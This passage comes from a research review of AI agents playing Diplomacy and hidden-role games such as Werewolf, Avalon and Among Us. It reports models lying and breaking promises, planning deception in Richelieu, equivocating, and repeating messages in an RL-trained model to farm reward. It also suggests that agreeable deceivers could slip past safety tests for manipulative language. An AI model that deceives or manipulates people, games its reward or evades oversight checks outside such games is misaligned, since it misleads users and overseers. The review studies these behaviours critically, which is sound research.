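Lies and sincere apologies worked clearly better than reasoning or appeals to empathy or fairness, although Duffy and colleagues put the success rate of lies at only 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models. An attempt succeeded if a country changed its label for Turkey from "enemy" to anything milder. This test is much easier than the one Wongkamjan and colleagues used for CICERO, which required the other player to change an order, because a country could easily call Turkey "unfriendly" and still attack it. The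 result also depends on how easily one small model is persuaded.

### How many promises the models broke

Duffy and colleagues tested whether four models kept the promises they made as France, using eight games for each model. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the promises. One copy looked for promises in each turn's messages and sorted them into four types. If it found several, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared that promise with France's orders for that turn.

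Of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35.2%) and Kimi-K2 the largest (51.2%). The share varied more between types of promise than between models.

| Model | Neutrality | Defense | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
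| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Neutrality means staying out of a conflict, and defense covers both non-aggression pacts and promises of protection. All four models broke far more promises to attack or give support than promises of these two kinds. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand how much a promise restricts their strategy, making promises that are easy to keep and breaking those that would limit them most.

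A simpler explanation is that a model can keep most promises of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correct order. Suppose again that Austria promises to support Italy's army from Greece into Bulgaria. The harness does not list that order, so Austria's model has to write it without help. If it gets the notation wrong and the second attempt also fails, Austria's army in Serbia holds, and the judge counts the promise as broken. If Austria had promised to leave Greece alone, it would have kept that promise even after the same two failures.

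Invalid orders can explain only part of the pattern, since they made up roughly 6% to 14% of all orders, but the models broke about 60% to 78% of these promises. Legal orders can also fail. Only about half of the models' orders to support a move succeeded, and some of the failures supported a move that nobody made. A model could also lose track of a promise between the conversation and writing its orders, because it had to rely on its own diary.

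The judge also defined promises broadly. Its instructions were to count phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements. If France proposed a joint attack on Munich, Russia declined and France dropped the idea, the judge could record a betrayal. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead looked for named moves and reported broken commitments as a share of all messages, so their figures of around 1% for people and CICERO can't be compared with the judge's.

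The judge's accuracy is also unclear. Duffy and colleagues ran it on 50 messages at three settings that varied the randomness of its answers, and the answers agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that about 68% agreement would have been expected by chance. All three judges were also the same model, which could make the same mistake at every setting.

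The figures for defense are better evidence of deliberate betrayal, because a model rarely attacks someone by accident. Kimi-K2 broke nearly half of its promises about defense, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke less than a fifth. Comparing overall rates is less fair to Kimi-K2, because almost half its promises were about joint attacks, which every model usually broke. If all four models had made the four types of promise in the same proportions as Gemini, Kimi-K2 and Mistral Small would each have broken about 48% of their promises.

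The harness could help separate lies from mistakes, because each model has to write in its diary whether it intends to keep its agreements. *When Agents Lie* (2026) used a similar method with three frontier models in six simpler games, where each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then acted. When agents made a different move from the one they had announced, they had usually planned to do so. In the settings with the most deception, over 90% of these moves were planned. The share varied between settings, so it was not a fixed trait of a model. It would probably be lower in Diplomacy, where a model has many more ways to fail to do what it intended.

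### Reputations from 2025

The builders' public accounts made much stronger claims about particular models. In Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, they described o3 as "a master manipulator" that won through lies and betrayal, while Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone", even when it was losing. These are impressions from watching 18 models over many games, and are not based on a count of lies or broken promises.

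The promise tracking can't confirm either description because it covered neither model, and the score table includes no Claude model. Claude 4 Opus was the only model in the paper that didn't increasingly rate everyone else as an enemy as it gained centers, which fits Claude's reputation. Other players continued to trust o3 as it grew, which could be true of a skilled liar or a reliable ally. Both descriptions are of particular models under particular prompts, so they are a poor guide to later models from the same companies.

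Two games with Kimi-K2 show how much a model's behavior can vary. In the first, it played France against Devstral-Small, which played Italy. In the fall of 1906, Kimi-K2 demanded that Italy pull back two armies, offering "peace with a secure Italian boot" if Italy agreed and threatening war if it refused. In return, Kimi-K2 would move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany. Italy met all its demands. In the spring of 1908, Kimi-K2 noted in its diary that the army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy, and used it to attack Rome.

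In the second game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 gave up the city although it could still have defended itself. o3 then tried to take Ankara too. By the fall of 1905 Turkey had no centers left, and Kimi-K2 responded by passing information about the other players to the country that had destroyed it.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 somehow assesses its opponents, dominating weak ones and submitting to strong ones. But it was also winning in the first game and under attack in the second, and it played a different country in each. A model that bullied when ahead and begged when behind, regardless of its opponents, would have behaved the same way. Replaying a turn from the same position with different opponents, which the harness already allows, would distinguish between the two explanations.

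### How models and people negotiate

Models also use a different mix of negotiation tactics in their messages than people do. Li and colleagues, who had labeled eight tactics in human games, found this by giving language models situations from webDiplomacy games and comparing their messages with the human ones. Further training on selected human messages brought the models' mix closer to people's.

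Three of the eight tactics are talking about moves, passing on information about other players, and giving reasons. The other five are more personal: building rapport, apologizing, complimenting, reassuring, and sharing opinions or feelings.

Three of the authors labeled 128 messages by hand to choose a language model for labeling the human games. Their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Given written instructions and examples, Qwen3-8B matched their labels more closely than the other two models they tried. The models also generally did better than the paid online workers who had labeled the same collection earlier. Apologies and compliments were easy to recognize, but even the best labeler had difficulty with opinions and feelings. Measured differences between models and people are therefore more reliable for how often they apologize than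 for how often they share their thoughts.

Writing more like people might not help a model win. Li and colleagues trained programs to predict from the tactics in a player's messages whether the player would gain supply centers. The programs were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common result. Players who wrote more also used more of every tactic, so some of this accuracy may come from how much players wrote.

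Talk about moves was the most useful predictor by a clear margin, followed by rapport. Li and colleagues explain this as a costly signal. Working out a detailed plan takes effort, and sharing it gives away information, so a player who does both is probably serious about cooperating. This makes sense for people with a few minutes per turn and six conversations to keep up. A language model can write an equally detailed plan in seconds, whether or not it will follow the plan, so the same message from a model is much weaker evidence that it will cooperate.

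## Separate planner or single model: Richelieu, DipLLM and training on whole games

CICERO is a modular agent with a separate planner. The general models in the harness are end-to-end agents, in which one language model both talks and chooses the moves. Other researchers have tried to make a single model play well by giving it a memory, training it to copy a planner's choices, or rewarding it for gaining centers.

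### Richelieu's routine

In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built an agent around GPT-4 without changing the model. On each turn, GPT-4 answers a fixed series of prompts. It first judges which countries are enemies or possible allies and what each wants. Because language models tend to chase short-term gains, it then sets a sub-goal, such as weakening a country that is growing too fast. Finally, it negotiates and then chooses orders that serve the sub-goal.

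Richelieu stores each turn's position, sub-goal, messages and orders, and later adds a score for how well the sub-goal turned out. When it drafts a new sub-goal, it looks up past turns with similar positions and goals, then uses their scores to revise the draft. Seven copies of Richelieu play each other to fill this memory. The memory grows but GPT-4 stays the same in this process, which Guan and colleagues call "self-evolving".

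In one example, Richelieu played France and was at war with Austria while Russia was close to defeating Turkey. Before self-play, Richelieu rejected Austria's offer of peace, and Russia won. After self-play, in a similar position, it sought peace with Austria so that Austria could fight Russia. France and Austria agreed to swap Naples and Munich, and France finished with the most centers.

Before writing a message, Richelieu considers whether the other player is lying and whether it needs to deceive that player. Its lies can therefore be deliberate, unlike CICERO's. In one game, Richelieu played Germany, and England proposed peace and a joint attack on France. Richelieu suspected a trick, so it pretended to accept, offered France peace, and kept its unit in Belgium. England attacked Belgium and failed.

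Guan and colleagues stress that Richelieu needs no human data. It needs no recorded human games, but its prompts include strategic advice that draws on books and articles about Diplomacy, such as allying with distant countries against neighbors. GPT-4 was presumably also trained on a lot of text about the game.

### Richelieu against CICERO

In games with messages, Guan and colleagues gave three countries to one agent and four to the other. The table shows how often each country won outright, or held the most centers when nobody won.

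| Countries | Richelieu won | CICERO won | Richelieu led a draw | CICERO led a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Richelieu, 3 CICERO | 6.8% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| 3 Richelieu, 4 CICERO | 6.7% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Guan and colleagues typically ran 1,000 games per test, with no human players. Richelieu's small lead over CICERO is probably real, at least when several copies of each agent share the board. In 1,000 games, the gap in wins alone could be due to chance, but Richelieu also led in more of the draws, and chance is unlikely to explain both.

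The next table shows what each part of the routine contributed. Three copies of each version played four copies of CICERO. "Defeated" means that a country lost all its centers or that another country won outright.

| Version | Won | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Adding judgments about other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Adding sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Adding the negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
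| Adding memory | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Adding self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Sub-goals helped most. The negotiation steps mainly helped Richelieu survive and had little effect on how often it won. The routine also worked with Llama 3, whose win rate was 2.3 points below CICERO's before self-play and almost the same afterwards.

A growing memory can also change games in ways that have little to do with skill. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan (2026) ran 61 games of a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China. Seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played, and each kept lessons from earlier games. The copy playing the weak state of Han also had to reflect on I Ching readings, tarot cards or a plain prompt.

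Han never won. Yan won most often when Han had the plain prompt (7 of 11 games), and Qin won most often when Han had tarot cards (5 of 10). Chan attributes the difference to memory and the interaction of the players, since the tarot readings did not change how cautious Han's individual decisions were. However, each version was a single series of games with a continuous memory, so one early result could have influenced all the later ones. Richelieu's memory could depend on luck in the same way, and running self-play several times from scratch would show how much.

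### How DipLLM chooses orders

*DipLLM* (2025) presents an agent that plays only no-press Diplomacy. The agent uses Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the main idea is to choose one unit's order at a time.

Instead of choosing among roughly 10²⁴ possible sets of orders, a model with 17 units makes 17 choices among about 26 options each, which is only 442 options in total. It can still coordinate the units, because each prompt includes the orders it has already chosen:

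π(a¹, a², …, aᴰ) = π(a¹) · π(a² given a¹) · … · π(aᴰ given all earlier orders)

Here aᵈ is the order for unit d, and D is the number of units.

In a sample prompt, DipLLM plays Turkey and has already ordered an army in Bulgaria and a fleet in the Aegean Sea to support a move to Greece by its fleet in the Ionian Sea. The prompt then lists six candidate orders for that fleet. Moving to Greece is the obvious choice, since moving to Naples would waste both supports.

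### What DipLLM learns to copy

The training target comes from piKL. Each complete set of orders a gets a weight of

w(a) = exp(Q(a) + β · log τ(a))

and its probability is its share of the total weight. Q and τ are again the expected score and the anchor policy, and β replaces λ as the anchor strength. The original piKL formula also divides the exponent by the anchor strength. Without that step, the probabilities are closer to equal unless the scores are scaled up.

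To turn this into a target for a single unit, the DipLLM team adds up the weights of all the ways to complete the orders. Suppose a player has one army and one fleet, with these invented weights:

| | Fleet attacks | Fleet holds |
|---|---|---|
| Army supports the attack | 6 | 1 |
| Army holds | 1 | 2 |

The army's support order has a total weight of 7 out of 10, so the model should choose it 70% of the time. If it does, the fleet should attack with probability 6/7. Multiplying the two gives 60%, which matches the supported attack's share in the full table. If the model chose the two orders independently, it would produce this combination 49% of the time. It would also produce a wasted support or an unsupported attack on 42% of its turns, compared with 20% in the target.

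The team proved that the two ways of choosing always match, but the proof applies only to the exact target, which requires adding up all the completions. That takes too long in a real position, so training uses only the weight of the set of orders that the search sampled. The model learns to imitate those orders, and more valuable ones count for more.

### How much data DipLLM needed

DipLLM learned from 500 games that DipNet had played, with piKL estimating the values. The team says this is 1.5% of the data CICERO required, but the percentage is rough because the CICERO paper gives no exact amount and the team estimated it from CICERO's processor use.

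It also leaves out the data used to train the models DipLLM learned from. DipNet supplied the games and the anchor policy, and Paquette and colleagues had trained it on more than 150,000 human games. The value function came from earlier reinforcement learning. DipLLM therefore needed little *additional* data to learn what an existing planner could already do. This is still useful, because when the team trained DipNet further on the same 500 games, DipLLM beat it by 6.7 points.

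Neither part of the method would have been enough by itself, as games against six copies of DipNet showed.

| Version of Llama 3 | Score |
|---|---|
| All orders at once, no training | 0.2% |
| All orders at once, with training | 0.8% |
| One order at a time, no training | 9.9% |
| One order at a time, with training | 29.4% |

### DipLLM's win over CICERO

In the main comparison, one agent played against six copies of another. No agent sent messages or used search during the games, so CICERO played without its dialogue or the planning that normally improves its first guess at each move.

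| Agent | Average score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% ± 0.1% | 22.3% |
| CICERO without search | 20.8% ± 0.3% | 20.5% |
| DORA | 5.7% ± 0.1% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% ± 0.1% | 1.1% |

The gap between DipLLM and CICERO is too large to be due to chance, but it shows only that DipLLM makes better immediate choices in silent games.

The team also tested DipLLM without search against CICERO with search, again in games without messages. One DipLLM played against six CICEROs and reportedly won more than 14.3% (one in seven) of the games, however much CICERO searched. DipLLM took only 10–20% as long per turn as CICERO.

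An appendix reports similar games, but the opponent is DipNet in its text and CICERO in its table. CICERO is more likely, because DipLLM scored only 16.7% in these games, compared with 29.4% against DipNet. DipLLM won 13.1% of the games, which doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier claim, because an equal share of wins is less than a seventh when some games end without a winner. An equal share of the score is 14.3%, and DipLLM was above that. Its score rose to 20.2% when it did a little searching of its own.

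DipLLM also easily beat general models from 2024 and early 2025. In a group with three of them, it scored 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o.

The results for Richelieu's approach are harder to reconcile. Guan and colleagues reported that Richelieu beat CICERO and five other programs in no-press games. The DipLLM team built an agent with the same kinds of prompts as Richelieu, but it played so badly that they left it out of the main comparison. Their version may have used a weaker model or lacked the memory that Richelieu gained from self-play.

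### Rewarding a model for its results

DipLLM learns by copying a planner. A model can instead learn from the results of its own games. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this in full-press Diplomacy, training Qwen3-235B at a cost of about $30,000.

The model played groups of 16 games from the same starting conditions. Training compared each game's reward R with the average of its group:

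advantage = R − average R of the 16 games

Training made the model's choices more likely if they came from games with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage was negative. The model received 1 point for each center it gained and lost 1 for each center it lost. It also received 0.2 for each center above its starting number and 0.02 for each message in a movement phase, and lost 0.1 for each badly formed command to the game software.

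Games lasted ten phases, which covers only the first few game years. So a betrayal that brought quick gains could earn a full reward even if it would have ruined the player later.

The team compared two runs of 3,200 games each. The model's reward kept rising in one run and leveled off in the other. The main difference they found was that only the successful model learned to use the command that ends a phase. At least part of the improvement thus came from learning to operate the software rather than to play Diplomacy.

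To find out what else had changed, Yan and colleagues had another language model read the transcripts and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable features. Over the successful run, the trained model increasingly:

- sent duplicate messages
- wrote duplicate diary entries
- wrote like an emperor, with royal titles and references to Napoleon
- switched to languages such as French and Italian
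- produced garbled text

The reward easily explains the duplicate messages, since 50 messages earned as much as capturing one center. Diary entries earned nothing, so the habit of repetition seems to have spread from messages to a similar action. The training also had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so nothing kept the model's language close to ordinary messages. CICERO's planner, by contrast, was anchored to human play.

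The evidence that training made the model more deceptive is weak. One hypothesis was that, as training went on, the model more often proposed peace just before attacking. When people were given this hypothesis as a hint, their accuracy at telling excerpts from early in training from later ones fell by 23 points. But the excerpts were short, and few could have shown both a promise and the attack that followed.

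The team also put ten of the trained model's habits, with examples, into the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 playing France. Its average game score rose from 38.20 to 43.65 (14.2%), with ten games per version. The reported p-value of 0.006 fits 20 games per version, but with ten, the same averages and spreads would give about 0.05, if the published spreads are standard deviations. The prompt also encouraged threats and bold attacks, and Duffy and colleagues had already found that aggressive prompts help passive models.

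### Legal orders and their consequences

The need to make legal moves is not a strong reason to prefer a separate planner, because a rules program can list the legal orders for any agent. DipLLM chooses from such a list, just as CICERO's planner does. Working out what the orders will do is harder than listing them.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on human no-press games by giving models the board and every player's orders and asking for the next board. GPT-6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, got the whole board right 40.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for assuming that every order succeeds. In movement phases, where units attack and support each other, GPT-6-Sol was right only 10.1% of the time. It usually placed nearly all the units correctly, but one misplaced unit can decide whether an attack works.

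A rules program does this calculation perfectly, and CICERO's planner relies on one. An end-to-end agent could call the same program, so this is a stronger argument for giving a language model tools than for having a separate planner choose the moves.

A rules program can't supply the other players' orders, though. When GPT-6-Sol knew only one player's orders, it predicted the whole board correctly 7.5% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did so 20.8% of the time after training on game records. Models also overestimated how often their plans would succeed. CICERO's planner also has to guess the other players' orders, but nobody seems to have tested it on the same positions.

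### Keeping words and moves together

In principle, a modular agent has a clear advantage in keeping its messages consistent with its orders. CICERO plans its orders before it writes a message, so a filter can compare the two. Richelieu bases both its messages and its orders on one sub-goal, but a sub-goal such as "weaken Russia" fits many different orders, and Guan and colleagues describe no check that a promised order matches the final one. DipLLM sends no messages, so the problem does not arise.

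None of these papers counts broken promises, so it is unclear how much the difference matters in play. An end-to-end agent could also imitate CICERO's procedure by choosing orders first, writing messages that match them, and rechecking its promises before the deadline.

People can inspect different parts of each agent's plan. CICERO's logs contain its intended orders, its predictions of other players' orders and the expected value of each option, but no strategy for later years. Richelieu writes its aims in plain words. These affect its play, since adding sub-goals greatly improved its results, but they may not fully explain why it chose an order. DipLLM gives only a probability for each order. Researchers had to analyze thousands of transcripts to find out what the trained Qwen3 had learned.

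### Data, cost and other games

CICERO needed the most preparation. It learned from millions of human messages, and its self-play used up to 448 GPUs, according to the DipLLM paper. Richelieu doesn't require training the model, but it has to send GPT-4 several prompts per turn and play many games to fill its memory. DipLLM takes little compute to train and run once a planner has produced its training examples.

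Richelieu should be the easiest to move to another game, because most of the work is rewriting the prompts. Guan and colleagues tried this with Werewolf, a hidden-role game. Without any self-play, their agent won 59.2% of its games as a werewolf, compared with 65% for the best agent designed for Werewolf. The 65% comes from another team's paper, so the opponents may have differed.

To play another game, CICERO's planner would need a new value function and a new anchor policy, though other researchers have reused piKL elsewhere. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reusing a training method from transferring a trained policy. The piKL examples show only that the method can be reused. Nobody has shown that DipLLM or the trained Qwen3 plays any other game better because it learned Diplomacy.

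### The missing matches

CICERO is still the only one of these agents with a substantial record against people in full-press games. The papers on Richelieu, DipLLM and the trained Qwen3 report no games against people. Li and colleagues trained models on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centers, but did not test whether the training helped the models win.

No one appears to have published results of full-press Diplomacy between a 2026 general model and CICERO with its search and dialogue both switched on. This is the most important missing match. The closest result is a narrow lead over CICERO by Richelieu, which used GPT-4. Newer models are far more capable, so one of them would probably beat CICERO using a similar routine and a rules program. A win with only the rules and a plain prompt is much less certain, since GPT-4 alone won 0.4% of its games and GPT-6-Sol still struggles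 to work out the result of a turn.

Even a clear win would not show which design is better, because the newer model would also be better at writing and at judging people. A fairer test would use the same 2026 model in both designs, choosing its own orders in one and writing messages for orders from CICERO's planner in the other. Both versions would need to play against people as well as programs, and their broken commitments would need to be counted the same way.

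## Hidden-role games: Werewolf, Avalon, Mafia and Blood on the Clocktower

Diplomacy players hide their plans, but everyone knows which country each player controls. In a hidden-role game, some players secretly belong to a hostile team. The best-known example is Werewolf, also called Mafia. A few players are werewolves and know who the other werewolves are. The rest belong to the village and know only their own role. Each night the werewolves secretly kill someone, and each day the survivors talk and then vote to remove one player. The village wins if it removes every werewolf. The werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

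Other hidden-role games also combine an informed minority, an uninformed majority, discussion and a vote. In Avalon, players vote on teams to send on missions, which evil team members can sabotage. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hide this knowledge, because the evil side can still win at the end by identifying Merlin. In Blood on the Clocktower, every player has a role with its own rules, and some of the information good players receive may be false.

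The majority needs information to have a good chance of winning. Suppose that two of seven players are werewolves, nobody has special powers, and the village votes players out at random. After the first night, two werewolves and four villagers remain, so the first vote has a 1/3 chance of hitting a werewolf. If it misses, the next night leaves two werewolves and two villagers, and the werewolves win. If it hits, the other werewolf faces three villagers after the next night, and the village has one last vote with a 1/4 chance of hitting. The village therefore wins about 8% of games (1/3 × 1/4). To do better, it needs to learn who the werewolves are from talk, votes and special roles such as the seer, who can check one player each night.

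Lying also works differently than in Diplomacy. Diplomacy players can change allies at any time, so they may break a promise they once meant, whereas a werewolf who claims to be a villager is lying when they say it. A werewolf cannot play well by being honest, so CICERO's approach of mostly saying what it planned to do would be useless. But teammates win or lose together, so they have no reason to betray each other, although they may sacrifice one member to help the rest.

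### From prompts to training

*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of programs for these games. Early programs followed fixed rules or used older machine learning, and communicated through rigid protocols. In 2023, Xu and colleagues had language models play Werewolf against each other using only prompts. Another team, also led by a Xu, soon had a language model propose several actions and trained a separate policy to choose among them. AvalonBench, also from 2023, tested how well language models play Avalon.

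The speeches in this early work were often empty. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes an agent that said "it is sad that player 2 was killed last night" and then urged the others to find the seer and the witch. The witch can save one player and poison another, so asking for her in public mainly helps the werewolves.

Public benchmarks followed. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* reports on seven models, with each pair playing ten Werewolf matches. GPT-5 came first and, according to The Decoder, won 96.7% of its matches, which would be 58 of 60. But Song and colleagues point to a strange failure in Foaster's games, in which a witch saved a villager from an attack and then believed a werewolf who claimed to have been the target. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced that Werewolf would also join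 Kaggle Game Arena, where models compete.

### Why rewarding wins was not enough

The obvious way to train a model for these games is to reward it for winning. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried this with small open models in six games in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. The model being trained played one seat among untrained models and received 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

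The results were poor. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 at one point but ended at 0.38. In Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and in One Night Werewolf, a shorter version with a single vote, it hardly changed. A villager can win or lose because of its teammates, however well it reasons, so the final result is weak evidence of which of its choices were good.

The Assassin in Avalon, who gets to guess who Merlin is at the end, was an exception and improved steadily with the same reward. Its result often depends on that single guess, so the reward is a much clearer signal. The trained Assassin also began to write very short replies during the missions and did little until the end.

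The team then trained two skills separately. One was social reading, which means working out hidden roles from what players say and do. For example, the model might have to name the werewolves and be rewarded with the F-score of its list. If the werewolves are players 2 and 5 and the model names 2 and 4, it scores 0.5. It gets this feedback immediately, whether or not its team goes on to win.

Every model tested got better at reading other players. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying teams in Avalon rose from 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, its F-score rose from 0.42 to 0.53 when measured after the first day of talk, and from 0.34 to 0.75 when measured after the third. The larger gain on the third day suggests that the model learned to use evidence from the game, since better guessing in general would have helped just as much on the first day.

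Social influence means changing what others do. In the team's Avalon test, the other players voted on a proposed mission team, read one message from the trained model, and voted again. The model's reward depended on whether the second vote had the intended outcome and on how many votes changed. The share of votes with the intended outcome rose by 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

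In a harder test, using One Night Werewolf, the trained model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and tries to direct votes toward someone else. DeepSeek-7B's success rose by 29 points, but Qwen3-4B's rose by only 2. Influencing other players is harder to learn than reading them because a good message still fails if they ignore it.

The two skills also depend on each other. Before any training, the team tried prompts that asked village players to plan their influence on others. For Qwen3-4B, this cut the win rate from 21% to 12%. A player who persuades the village to remove the wrong person does more harm than one who stays quiet. A prompt that also asked the model to track its suspicions raised the rate to 34%.

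### How far the training transferred

Finally, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained all the players on one side together, with a reward of roughly this form:

reward = a × reading + b × influence + c × useful events − penalties

The useful events included removing an opponent, and the penalties covered badly formed answers and revealing information that should stay secret. Although winning itself was not rewarded, the win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to about 70% in Avalon.

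The paper presents this as evidence that better social skills lead to wins. But the village wins by removing enough werewolves, so rewarding each removal is close to rewarding the win. The experiment shows that frequent, specific rewards work much better than a single reward at the end. It is weaker evidence that reading and influencing other players was enough on its own.

The trained village players also beat werewolves played by models they had not trained against. They won 96% of 100 games against Qwen3-4B, 94% against the much newer Qwen3.7-Max and 72% against Kimi-K2.5. So the training did more than exploit one opponent's habits, but these results only show transfer to new opponents in the same game and on the same side. The paper does not test whether a model trained on Werewolf plays Avalon better.

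The evidence about influence is also weaker in these games than in the earlier tests. The trained policy controlled every village player, so most of the players who followed its suggestions were copies of itself. Copies might recognize each other's writing style, which would let them identify the werewolves without deduction. Giving a few village seats to other models would show how much this matters.

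Raters who did not know which version they were judging also preferred the trained players, scoring them 2.52 out of 5 on average, up from 1.43 before training. That is still not a high score, given that the trained village nearly always wins. The paper describes the raters as people, but it also checks the results without the games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, because of overlap with its "scalable evaluator". This suggests that a model supplied many of the ratings.

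### Reasons that change the answer

CaM-Wolf uses a different reward to improve the village's reasoning. For each player it suspects, the model has to list the evidence, explain its reasoning and name a role. It gains 1 point if the role is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. If the role is correct, another language model deletes one piece of cited evidence from the record of the game, and the model judges the player again. If the answer stays the same, that evidence apparently did not matter, and the model loses a share of a point. It also loses half a point if deleting something it did not cite changes its answer.

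Suppose the model correctly calls player 3 a werewolf, citing as evidence that player 3 voted against the seer and told two different stories. Deleting the vote changes the answer, but deleting the stories does not. One of the two pieces of evidence was unnecessary, so the model scores 0.5 instead of 1.

This could penalize a good argument. If either fact alone were enough to identify player 3, deleting one would not change the answer. The model would lose half a point for each fact and score zero, even though it had more than enough evidence for its conclusion.

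Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested the agent in seven-player games with two werewolves, a seer, a guardian and three ordinary villagers. Each percentage below comes from 50 games. The untrained agents were given a simple prompt to reason before each action.

| Agent | Opponent | Wins as village | Wins as werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 28% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | 18% | 70% |
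| CaM-Wolf (trained Qwen2.5-72B) | GPT-4o | 38% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 24% | 76% |
| CaM-Wolf (trained Qwen2.5-72B) | Qwen2.5-72B | 52% | 88% |

Training more than doubled the village's wins against both opponents. It helped the werewolves less, probably because the reward was for identifying other players' roles, which werewolves don't need as much. The deletion test's contribution is less clear. Without that part of the reward, CaM-Wolf won 56% of its games against GPT-4o instead of 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

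The agent's deductions were still weak. When asked for the other players' roles after the second day's discussion, it was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for untrained Qwen. Three of the seven players are ordinary villagers, so always answering "villager" would be right about 43% of the time. That figure would be lower if the question covered only survivors, since werewolves tend to live longer than villagers. But the village evidently won half its games against Qwen without knowing most players' roles.

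### Whether persuasive players do better

In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a questionnaire that scored how far they tended to assert themselves or accommodate others. The models then played Werewolf in randomly assigned roles. The more persuasive models won less often, with win rates between 40% and 51%, compared with 54% to 57% for the more compliant ones.

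Each model played 72 games, so each win rate has a standard error of about six points. The models also differ in much more than persuasiveness. All of them scored between 86.0 and 94.6 on the questionnaire, so "compliant" means only slightly less assertive than the others. The results are therefore weak evidence that compliance helps, and there is no sign in them that an assertive style does.

The team also ran 20 games with each of six fixed assignments of models to roles. Werewolves won 45% of the games in two assignments where compliant models played them, and 10% in two where persuasive models did. An agreeable werewolf may attract less attention. The authors point out that this would be a problem for safety tests that look for pushy or manipulative language.

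*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about style because its experiment changed only the wording of messages. The researchers saved 30 Werewolf games at the start of each in-game day, then replayed the days while a program rewrote one player's messages in simpler, richer, blunter or more polite language. They also ran checks meant to keep the claims the same.

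They also replayed each day without rewriting anything, because the model playing the game does not always give the same answer twice. This changed 14.2% of the other players' votes. Simpler or richer language changed votes about four percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did, but the difference could be due to chance, given how many comparisons the team made.

Rewriting also did not change players' ratings of each other's reliability more than an ordinary replay did. This measure counts changes in either direction, so it could miss a small shift that always went the same way. The test of indirect politeness is also weak, because two reviewers agreed that the meaning had survived in only 8% of those rewrites. Within these limits, the experiment suggests that models in Werewolf respond mainly to what a player claims and much less to how the player phrases it.

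### Vague answers in Among Us

Players can also deceive by saying as little as possible. In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a map while impostors secretly kill them. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk and vote. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games between copies of Llama 3.2 and had Gemini sort the deceptive statements.

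| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Admits being near a room but did not really see what happened | 91.2% |
| Falsification | Claims to have been in one room after killing someone in another | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Mentions finishing tasks but not the killing nearby | 0.7% |
| Unclear or missing | Broken or empty reply | 6.0% |

None of these types predicted who won. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages plain falsehoods and leaves vagueness as the low-risk alternative.

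The small share of messages labeled as concealment is doubtful, because a classifier can easily miss what a message omits. Equivocation was also the most common label for innocent crewmates, so some of it may be the ordinary vagueness of a weak model with little to report. The paper also reports more equivocation in games with more votes to remove someone, and interprets this as a response to suspicion. But games with more votes usually have more meetings, which produce more statements of every kind.

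The study used only Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, so it can't show that language models in general avoid outright lies. Newer models readily lie outright when a game requires it.

### A deception in Blood on the Clocktower

For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 having models play Blood on the Clocktower. The evil team includes a Demon, who kills a player each night, and helpers called minions. The good team wins by executing the Demon. In each of the 386 games used to rank the models, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team.

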